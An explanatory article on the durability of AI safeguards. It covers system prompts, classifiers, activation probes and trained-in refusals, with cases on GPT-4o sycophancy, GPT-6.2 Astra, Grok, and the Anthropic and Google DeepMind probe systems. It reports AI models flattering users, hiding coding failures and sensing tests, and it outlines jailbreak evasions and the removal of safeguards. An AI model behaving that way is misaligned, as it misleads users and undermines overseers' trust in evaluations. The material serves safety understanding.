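# Durability of Inference-Time Safety Patches and Trained-In Safety in AI Models

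## Kinds of safeguards and who controls them

Companies that develop large AI models try to keep them from causing harm, such as by helping with a cyberattack. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent such harm. Some safeguards are built into the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training can adjust the weights so that the model declines harmful requests or lacks dangerous knowledge. Other safeguards act only during inference, when the finished model produces an answer. They include written instructions, filters, and tools that work on the model's internal computations.

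A company can add a safety instruction to its product for all users in an afternoon and delete it just as quickly. Safety training takes more work, and its effects stay with the model's weights when they are copied, but anyone who has the weights can retrain them. How long a safeguard lasts therefore depends a good deal on where it is implemented and who controls that part of the system.

### One request in three settings

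Suppose someone asks a model to write ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The person can use an app made by the provider, the company that runs the model for others. They can also use another company's product, such as a coding assistant, that sends their text to the provider through an application programming interface (API), a channel between two programs. If the developer has published the model's weights, the person can instead download them and run the model on a private machine.

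One model can be available through all these routes. The Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to API customers, and finally as full weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the AI-safety organization Concordia AI, gives this release as an example of opening a model in stages.

| Layer | Provider's app | Another company's product, over the API | Downloaded copy |
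|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Provider | The company that built the product | Whoever runs the copy |
| Input and output filters | Provider | Provider; the company can add its own | Whoever runs the copy |
| Weights | Provider | Provider; the company can have a version fine-tuned if the provider offers this | Whoever runs the copy |
| Activations | Provider | Provider | Whoever runs the copy |

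**System prompt.** A product usually places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's text, such as the ransomware request. These instructions may tell the model to decline certain topics. In an app, the provider writes them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, occasionally revises its apps' system prompts, but according to its *System prompts*, the revisions do not apply to the API. A company that builds on the API writes its own system prompt and need not mention safety in it. Someone with a downloaded copy of a model can leave the system prompt blank. A system prompt affects the model only because training taught it to follow such instructions.

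**Input filter.** Next, a filter checks the request. The filter is usually a classifier, a separate and often smaller AI model that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless. It might well block the ransomware request in the provider's app. It might also block the request in the coding assistant, because providers run classifiers on API traffic too. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes automated checks that cover ChatGPT, the company's coding agent Codex and its API.

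The provider can also act against the customer. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk and warns an organization whose requests repeatedly score high. If the high-risk requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends the organization's access to the model. It can also block a single user of the organization's product. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe a similar arrangement, introduced in October 2026, in which a company that resells access can label requests by end customer, so that a penalty applies to one customer and not to the whole company.

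API customers have little say over these classifiers. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that Anthropic sets the safeguards for each model and policy area, though customers can choose to send a declined request to another Claude model from a list Anthropic permits. Customers can also add filters and later remove them. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* points them to a free moderation service and mentions building their own filter as an alternative. The provider has no filter on a downloaded copy of a model, because requests to that copy never pass through the provider's computers.

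**The model and its weights.** If a request gets past the filter, or there is no filter, most models will still decline to write ransomware because developers fine-tune them to. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data, which changes its weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are example inputs paired with the answers the developer wants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Refusal training uses these methods to teach the model to decline harmful requests, either by including refusals in the examples or by having people rate refusals higher.

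All three settings start from the same trained refusals if the weights are the same, but they differ in who can change those refusals. The provider can retrain the model at any time. An API customer can have it retrained only through a fine-tuning service, in which the provider trains a version of the model on the customer's data without handing over the weights. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning over an API can override a model's safety training even though the provider still hosts the model. The owner of a downloaded copy can retrain it without the provider's service or permission.

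Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a request. They differ for every text, whereas weights stay fixed between requests. Engineers can use activations for defense through probes and steering. A probe is a small classifier, trained on one model's activations, that flags harmful requests based on the model's internal state and not the wording alone. Steering changes the activations along a chosen direction to strengthen or weaken a behavior such as refusal. An API customer ordinarily sends and receives only text, so they cannot install or remove either tool. Someone with the weights can install or remove either, and can also steer the model away from refusing.

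**Output filter.** Last, a filter can check the answer. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes how, since Claude 4, classifiers have been able to stop an API response while the model is still producing it. OpenAI sometimes withholds the whole response from a suspect user until it passes a check. On the private machine, the model's output goes straight to the screen unless the owner has set up a filter.

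Because the filters are separate from the weights, a provider can vary a model's safeguards by customer without retraining it. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, both built on the same underlying model. For Fable 5, classifiers detect requests about offensive cybersecurity, among other subjects, and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 customers in the cyberdefense group get the model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a program for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

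### Wrappers, activation-level defenses and trained-in safety

Wrappers are safeguards outside the model, such as system prompts, filters and separate classifiers. Activation-level defenses include probes and steering. Wrappers and activation-level defenses are both inference-time patches, because a developer adds them when the model runs, without changing the weights. Trained-in safety is safe behavior, or a lack of dangerous knowledge, that results from training and is stored in the weights.

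The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to produce, also separates safeguards "baked into the model parameters" from external ones that operate during deployment. It counts monitors of a model's internal computation as external, which makes sense in terms of control, since whoever runs the model decides whether to run the monitor. But external safeguards can differ in durability. An input filter works on text, which is the same whichever model receives it, whereas a probe depends on the particular weights that produced the activations in its training data. If those weights change, the pattern the probe learned to recognize may shift, and the probe can then fail even though no one has changed it.

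Trained-in safety also takes two forms, learned refusal and the absence of a dangerous skill. A model that has learned to refuse may still be able to write ransomware, and a change that disables the refusal makes that ability available again. If the model never learned the skill, disabling refusal doesn't provide it, although someone could still try to teach it or supply the missing information in the prompt.

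Some safeguards are harder to categorize. Engineers can write a steering change permanently into the weights, so that it is part of every copy of them, as trained-in safety is. A classifier published alongside an open model is still a wrapper, because users decide whether to run it. Control over a classifier can also be split. At the University of California San Diego, Triton AI's *Safety and security* describes how developers can check requests with gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that applies whatever written policy it is given. OpenAI trained the classifier, the university hosts it, and the developer supplies the policy and can stop calling the classifier.

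Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone with access to a model can trivially disable its external filters, but that releasing the filters with the model is still very valuable. Tse and colleagues largely agree, arguing that such add-ons prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated attackers and give other developers something to build on. Most people who download a model presumably don't want to make it dangerous, so they may leave a filter in place for years even if it is easy to remove.

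### How to test durability

The two tests of a safeguard's durability are who can remove it (the provider, a customer, or anyone) and whether it survives four ordinary events in a model's lifecycle.

- **The provider's update.** A provider may replace the weights, the system prompt, the classifiers or all of them, and any of these changes can add a safeguard or lose one. On a hosted model the change reaches every user at once. Owners of downloaded copies get it only if they choose to install it, as both Tse and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stress. This works in both directions: a provider cannot repair old copies, but it cannot weaken them either.
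- **A customer's fine-tuning.** New training leaves wrappers where they were and changes the weights beneath them, including the weights that produce refusals. The customer need not intend any harm. Tse and colleagues list the erosion of safety training by harmless data among the accident risks of open models.
- **Quantization.** This means storing the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits. People quantize models to run them on cheaper hardware, usually with no thought of safety, but the rounding alters nearly every weight a little, and trained-in safety consists of nothing but weights.
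- **Open release.** An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Publication puts the provider's own filters and monitoring out of play for every downloaded copy. In the view of Tse and colleagues, safety training is then the only protection that continues to apply. The provider cannot call the copies back. Theft of a closed model's weights would have a similar effect, without the preparation that a planned release allows.

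Tampering is any change to a model's weights or activations that weakens its safeguards, whether or not anyone intended that effect. Fine-tuning and quantization can both be tampering, and Casper and colleagues also list steering, merging two models, and pruning (deleting part of a model's weights), among other methods. They also claim that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, no trained-in safeguard is permanent, and the useful measure is tamper resistance, which is how much effort and lost capability it takes to remove the safeguard. Partial losses also count, and researchers can detect them with a scale such as the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a model complies more fully with harmful requests.

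Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open model into four groups, from ordinary users who don't modify the weights to actors with resources comparable to the developer's. Once the weights are public, a safeguard that only experts can remove protects against everyone else only until one expert publishes a version without it, which ordinary users can then download and run.

### Removal and evasion

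Durability concerns the removal of safeguards, as when the company that built the coding assistant deletes its own filter or the owner of a downloaded copy trains the refusals out. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer by evading safeguards that are still in place. For example, the person with the coding assistant might present the ransomware request as a harmless exercise, and the classifier might let it through.

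Fable 5 provides an example of each. Soon after the launch, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt the model into identifying software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The classifiers were running the whole time, and Anthropic responded by training a better one, according to its report *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic itself had lifted those safeguards for the cyberdefenders who use Mythos 5, so they didn't need to prompt around them.

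Evading a safeguard and removing it can produce the same harmful answer, word for word, so the answer alone does not show which one happened. The remedies, however, differ a great deal. Evasion has to work again with each new request, and the provider of a hosted model can watch for it and improve the filter. When someone removes a safeguard from a downloaded copy, it stays off for every later request, and the provider will probably never know.

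## Instructions added after an update: GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra

When an update makes a hosted model behave badly, its provider can add corrective instructions to the system prompt or restore the previous weights. OpenAI did both in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. A sycophantic model flatters its users and agrees with them, even when they are wrong or about to do something dangerous.

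OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29, 2025) called the updated model overly flattering or agreeable. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) listed more serious effects: the model validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

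### What changed in training

Between GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 and the second account, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Each involved a new round of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, reward signals score the model's responses on such things as whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The model's behavior depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how heavily it weights each one.

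OpenAI's April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how a sycophantic model may exploit its raters' quirks to make its answers look better without being better.

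In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, it was less inclined to blame a single cause. Its early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

GPT-4o's earlier restraint was a form of trained-in safety that depended on a balance among reward signals. OpenAI changed that balance for other reasons and weakened the restraint without meaning to. Harmless fine-tuning by a customer can accidentally erode refusals, and a provider's own training can evidently do something similar to other safe behavior.

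### Why the tests missed it

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of the model's skills and personality, had experienced staff talk to it, and ran safety evaluations. It then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product.

The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

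The automated results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers had said that its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update rather than hold it back over a few people's impressions. In its second account, OpenAI called this decision "the wrong call."

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had just trained the model to earn a thumbs-up. A model that had learned to please its users would therefore do well on the test because of the fault. A measure that didn't depend on users' approval, such as how often the model corrects someone who is confidently wrong, would have been more likely to detect it.

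### New instructions on Sunday, old weights on Monday

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. It watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

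OpenAI said it added the new instructions to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly," but gave no measurement of how well they worked. The instructions were in use on the updated model for less than two days before the old model replaced it everywhere, so it is hard to know how well they would have held up over weeks of use.

OpenAI did not explain in detail why the instructions weren't enough, but a plausible reason is that they left the sycophantic weights in place. Training had made agreeable answers more likely in all sorts of conversations, and a short text had to counteract that tendency in each of them. Restoring the old weights removed the tendency itself. It also removed the rest of the update, including any real improvement in the use of memory or fresher data, because OpenAI had trained all the changes into a single model. A company can delete an instruction separately,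 but it usually can't remove one unwanted trait from a trained model and leave the rest exactly as it was.

The rollback worked because OpenAI still had the earlier version and ran every copy of the model itself. A developer cannot roll back open weights that people have already downloaded.

Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its process for approving updates. It also committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is indirect and the A/B test results look good. It planned an optional early testing phase for some releases and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

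### GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a model for difficult projects, and GPT-6.2 Sol, a more efficient model for everyday work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer and users intend. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

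An omission like this can cause harm even when the user isn't malicious. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a payment system and run the tests. If the agent can't find the test file and reports only that the fix is finished, the programmer may deploy untested code.

Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a headline from the technology site The New Stack that OpenAI's tests show Astra to be twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen notes that the headline does not identify the model used for comparison. It is presumably GPT-6 Astra. Even then, a doubling could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 60%, and the difference matters to a programmer. Owen advises running the tests and reading the code changes to check the agent's claim that it has finished.

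OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, and says they substantially reduce the omissions. Unlike the Sunday-night change to ChatGPT, these instructions are meant to compensate for a weakness OpenAI already knew about when it chose to release the model. In 2025 the company listed deception among the problems that could block a launch. Releasing GPT-6.2 does not necessarily break that commitment, since OpenAI found the problem, disclosed it and acted to reduce it. But users' protection from this fault depends partly on instructions outside the model's weights.

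Those instructions are part of Codex. OpenAI also offers the two models in ChatGPT Work, its own product, where it can add the instructions whenever it likes, and through the API, where a company that builds its own coding agent writes its own system prompt. The model that company uses has the same tendency to leave out obstacles but doesn't come with the Codex instructions. Unless OpenAI adds equivalent instructions to API requests, the company has to write some and test whether they work with its own tools and tasks.

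Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports another decline in the same release. According to the system card, OpenAI's account of the models' safety testing, the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI adjusted where they refuse high-risk requests, which in Mowshowitz's reading partly mitigated the problem. An update that improves a model's conduct in simulated workplaces can therefore weaken its honesty about obstacles and its resistance to jailbreaks, so each of the three needs its own test.

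### When the instructions cause the harm: Grok

A model that follows good instructions will often follow bad ones. Grok's developer, xAI, had two clear examples in 2025, both involving the Grok account that replies to users' posts on the social network X.

On May 14, 2025, Grok's account began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt that bypassed the company's review process and directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

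In July the account posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler. This time xAI traced the cause to an update in the software that fed instructions to the bot, and said the underlying language model was not responsible. The update was active for 16 hours. xAI's engineers looked for the harmful lines by removing parts of the instructions and comparing the results. The lines they identified included instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone and context of the post being answered. If the post was hateful, the second instruction encouraged a hateful reply. xAI said the instructions had led the bot to ignore its core values in some circumstances to be engaging.

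xAI had an interest in blaming a few lines of text and sparing its model, and its account does not entirely clear the model. A model with more firmly trained refusals might have declined to praise Hitler whatever the prompt said about political correctness. Still, the episode demonstrates how much a small edit can do when the training gives way to it. The promises that xAI made in May did not prevent the July incident, which came through an ordinary software update and not through an employee's secret edit.

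The two incidents are easier to diagnose than the GPT-4o case because engineers can delete a sentence from a prompt, run the same model again and see what changes. OpenAI could offer only an early assessment of how several training changes had combined to produce sycophancy, because testing that properly would require training more versions of the model. Prompt faults are also easier to reverse, but they are easier to introduce too, and on a hosted service they reach users as fast as a repair does.

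### Election answers in the app and over the API

A customer or an outside tester may not know which instructions and other safeguards are active. Suppose a nonprofit asks a model about voting rules through the API, gets many wrong or outdated answers, and publishes the error rate. The provider might object that some of its safeguards run only in its own app and were not active in the test.

The provider could be right. Anthropic's revisions to its system prompts, for example, apply to the Claude apps but not the API, and an app can have other features that a bare API request lacks. This could matter for election information, since registration deadlines and polling places can change after a model's training ends. A model may answer correctly in an app that tells it to look up current rules, but give last year's rules without that help.

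The nonprofit could test whether the missing safeguards explain the errors by asking the app the same questions in the same week. If the error rates were about equal, the missing safeguards couldn't explain most of the errors, because those safeguards should have been running in the app. If the app did much better, the published rate would overstate how often the app's users get wrong answers.

Even then, the provider's objection would imply that some voters lack its safeguards. Voters can also ask about elections in public products that other companies build on the API, and safeguards that exist only in the provider's own app would not protect them there unless those companies add their own. An API test therefore measures behavior that voters can encounter, but testers should report it as a test of the API and include the system prompt and tools they used.

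### What to retest, and when

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, a card for its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) update on October 7, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. These cover different models, but a customer who always moved to the newest one could have changed weights three times in eleven weeks. A safety result from early September would be weak evidence about the model in use by late November.

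After each change of weights, it makes sense to test the model with and without the product's instructions. Testing with them measures what users of that product will experience. Testing without them measures what the instructions have to compensate for, and is closer to what an API customer receives. Old instructions need testing against new weights just as new ones do, because they can outlast their purpose. For instance, text that OpenAI wrote to restrain a sycophantic model might make a more balanced one needlessly blunt.

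A change to the instructions also needs testing, even though the weights stay the same. The tests have to cover more than the behavior the edit is meant to improve. An instruction to be engaging might pass a test of whether users enjoy the replies but fail badly on a test of how the bot answers an extremist. The provider also has to repeat the tests in each product, because the same model can have a different prompt, tools and filters in each.

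Repeated tests are less informative if the model can tell that it is being tested. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he regards similar scores from one model to the next as a sign of decline. Although this is a judgment rather than a measurement, it is a good reason to monitor how a model behaves in real use after release. In the GPT-4o case, two days of real use exposed a problem that pre-launch tests had missed.

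## Classifiers and probes in hosted models: Claude and Gemini

A system prompt works only if the model follows it. Classifiers and probes don't depend on the model's compliance, because they score a conversation separately and the provider's software can stop a response whatever the model was about to write. In January 2026 Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a detailed account of such safeguards. Both companies combine probes, which need little compute, with language-model classifiers, which need more. A user can't tell which of the two stopped a response, but they differ in how well they keep working when the model changes.

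### The exchange classifier and the cascade

Anthropic developed its first Constitutional Classifiers to stop its models from helping people obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written description of prohibited, borderline and clearly permitted uses. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic generated synthetic prompts and answers for each category, then fine-tuned language models on them to block the harmful ones. One classifier checked the prompt and another the answer.

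*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in that arrangement. An attacker could get a harmful request past the input classifier by scattering it through harmless-looking text. An attacker could also have the model disguise its answer to get it past the output classifier, which checked the answer without the question. Disguises like these tend to make the model less capable. Two of the attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, respectively. The gap between those two results worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability even less.

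Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the question and the answer together. It checks the prompt first, then checks the answer in batches of tokens (words or parts of words) as the model writes, rereading the whole conversation each time. Anthropic's standard input classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, worked well for this, so the company didn't have to train a special one. But the safeguards needed about 50% more computation, because Haiku is larger than the old output classifier.

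To reduce compute, the researchers added a smaller classifier that checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger classifier that makes the decision. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because it only escalates exchanges and never refuses them, but it must catch attacks, since any it misses never reach the larger classifier. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this two-stage cascade used less than a fifth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone.

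### The linear probe

In the final system, a linear probe replaces the small classifier. A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces activations. The probe multiplies every activation by a weight that it learned in training and adds up the results:

score = *w* · *a* + *b*

probability of harm = σ(score)

Here *a* is the list of activations from all the layers, *w* is the list of the probe's weights, and *b* is a constant. The sigmoid function σ converts any score into a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes about 0.88, and a score of −2 becomes about 0.12.

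The model already computes its activations to answer the user, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's open Gemma 3 models. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-weight version would need about 377,000 operations per token. Running the 4-billion-weight version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had earlier found that probes were about as accurate as medium-sized language-model monitors while using around a millionth of the computation.

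A single token can get a high score by accident, so during training the researchers averaged the scores of 16 consecutive tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2 each, the average is about −1.4 and the probability of harm is about 0.2. Without averaging, that one token would give a probability above 0.99. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives the latest tokens the most weight, so it stores only one number between tokens.

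Another difficulty was that each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe must score every token. A harmful exchange often begins with harmless text, and ordinary training would penalize the probe for scoring that text as harmless. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores. This penalized the probe only lightly for giving the harmless beginning a low score, but heavily for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange.

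When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to an external classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65. If the classifier gives −4, the score falls to −0.7, so a strong enough result from either one can outweigh the other. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, the probe alone missed about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly matching the Haiku classifier, and the combination did better than either. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did.

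### What the paid attackers found

Anthropic tested each design by paying outsiders to attack it, which is known as red-teaming. Participants received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and tried to find one prompting strategy that would extract detailed answers to all of them. The top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign. Language models graded each answer against a list of details that a model without safeguards would give. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half of the listed details.

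| System | Model guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Cost relative to older system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% |
| Final system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% |

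The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the older system, but the counts are small. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up about four vulnerabilities on average, with about a one in five chance of finding two or fewer. For the final system, the expected number at the same rate would be between three and four, with about a 12% chance of finding at most one. The table suggests an improvement but doesn't establish how large it is.

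Attackers also needed more time against the newer systems. Four attacks on the older system got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail, after an average of 27 hours' work by the participants' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, after 100 hours. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none of them got all eight answers at that level. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

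Anthropic also changed the conditions between campaigns. For the cascade and the final system, it replaced four of the eight questions, raised the rewards for the most general attacks and gave participants sample questions with their grading criteria. The researchers found that such samples made attackers more efficient, so this change probably didn't make the newer systems look more robust. A more serious caveat is that the paid participants were not the strongest attackers. Experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks (ones that work on most questions in a field) for the two-stage cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how such experts fared against the final system.

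### Ten million exchanges

A safeguard that interrupts too many harmless conversations is unlikely to last, because the provider will be pressed to loosen it. Anthropic therefore tested the final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in a shadow deployment where the classifiers scored conversations without acting on the results. The system flagged 0.05% of the traffic. The first Constitutional Classifiers, in the version published in 2025, had refused 0.38%.

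In ten million exchanges, a rate of 0.38% means 38,000 refusals and 0.05% means 5,000. Only a small part of this improvement came from the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older system, it refused 0.073% of production traffic, or 7,300 in ten million. The two-stage cascade refused only 3,600, fewer than the final system, but it cost about eight times as much to run. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the external classifier would check only 550,000 of the ten million exchanges.

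The researchers don't report how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful. Serious requests for help with weapons are presumably rare, so most of the 5,000 are probably false alarms. These won't be spread evenly among users, since a biologist could trigger them regularly while someone planning a holiday may never trigger one.

Classifiers that cover more subjects interrupt more work. For Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports Anthropic's figure that requests fall back to the older model in under 5% of sessions. A session can contain many exchanges, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05%. After the launch, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe more permitted harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier to trigger on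 far fewer of them.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind built its probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These are hard for any classifier to identify, because a request to attack a system can closely resemble a request to defend one. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them only on prompts, leaving the model's answers for future work.

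They found that probes trained on short prompts could fail almost completely on long ones. A simple probe scores every token and averages the scores. If a 200-token attack scores 4 per token on its own, the average is 4 and the probe flags it. If the same attack sits inside 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that score −1 each, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for harmless code. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but its weights always add up to one, so the harmful tokens in a very long prompt may still get only a small share.

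Training on long prompts solves this, but it cost 22 times as much, and prompts of up to a million tokens produce more activations than the processors' memory can hold. The researchers instead looked for designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
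| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest ten-token window (the chosen design) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The running average came from Anthropic. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had seen the same dilution in Claude, so they used the highest value the running average reached anywhere in the prompt. MultiMax, a new design, has several scoring units, called heads, and takes the single highest-scoring token from each, so surrounding text doesn't dilute a harmful passage's score. But the more harmless tokens a prompt contains, the more likely one is to score high by accident,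 and the version in the table flagged most harmless long prompts.

As a compromise, the chosen design calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one. This makes it hard for one odd token to raise a window's score and prevents text outside the window from lowering it. The design performs nearly as well as the probe trained on long prompts and takes less compute to train.

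Google DeepMind also uses a cascade, with two thresholds. Prompts with probe scores below the lower threshold pass, and those above the upper one count as attacks. Only the prompts in between go to a language model instructed to classify them. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in this role, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, which reflects the priorities of a public service. The differences are uncertain because the error bars of most settings overlap.

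The Google DeepMind researchers write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", meaning attacks that someone adjusts to get past a particular defense. They cite other work arguing that this may be impossible. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks to disguise them, the chosen probe missed 42.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. Anthropic's results, which look far better, measure something else. Its attackers needed one strategy that worked on more than five questions and produced detailed answers, whereas Google DeepMind counted every disguised prompt that got past the detector. Anthropic's system also had a second chance to catch an attack, when the model began to answer.

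### A text classifier on a new model

An external classifier reads only text, so a provider can place it in front of a new model without refitting it, and Anthropic has done so. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a bug bounty on the classifiers planned for that model while they guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. It then continued the bounty on Opus 4 with the deployed classifiers.

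The comparison between the older classifiers and the exchange classifier also involved different models, Sonnet 3.7 for the older system and Opus 4 for the newer. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this made little difference, because earlier work had found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifier. They may well be right, but their experiment doesn't test this, because they changed the classifier and the model together. A direct test would change only the model.

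Updating a model can make a classifier's task harder, even if the classifier works exactly as before. A more capable model may understand harmful requests that are more elaborately disguised, or give dangerous answers unlike any in the classifier's training examples. A text classifier therefore needs retesting with each new model, though it probably won't need rebuilding.

A classifier that does badly in tests can be retrained quickly. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a method in which a language model writes many variations on a newly discovered jailbreak and the company trains a classifier on them. Creating the classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one to two hours, although putting it into production can take days. In a test on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, training on variations of the first half cut the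 success rate of attacks in the second half from 11% to 0.53%. The false alarm rate on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

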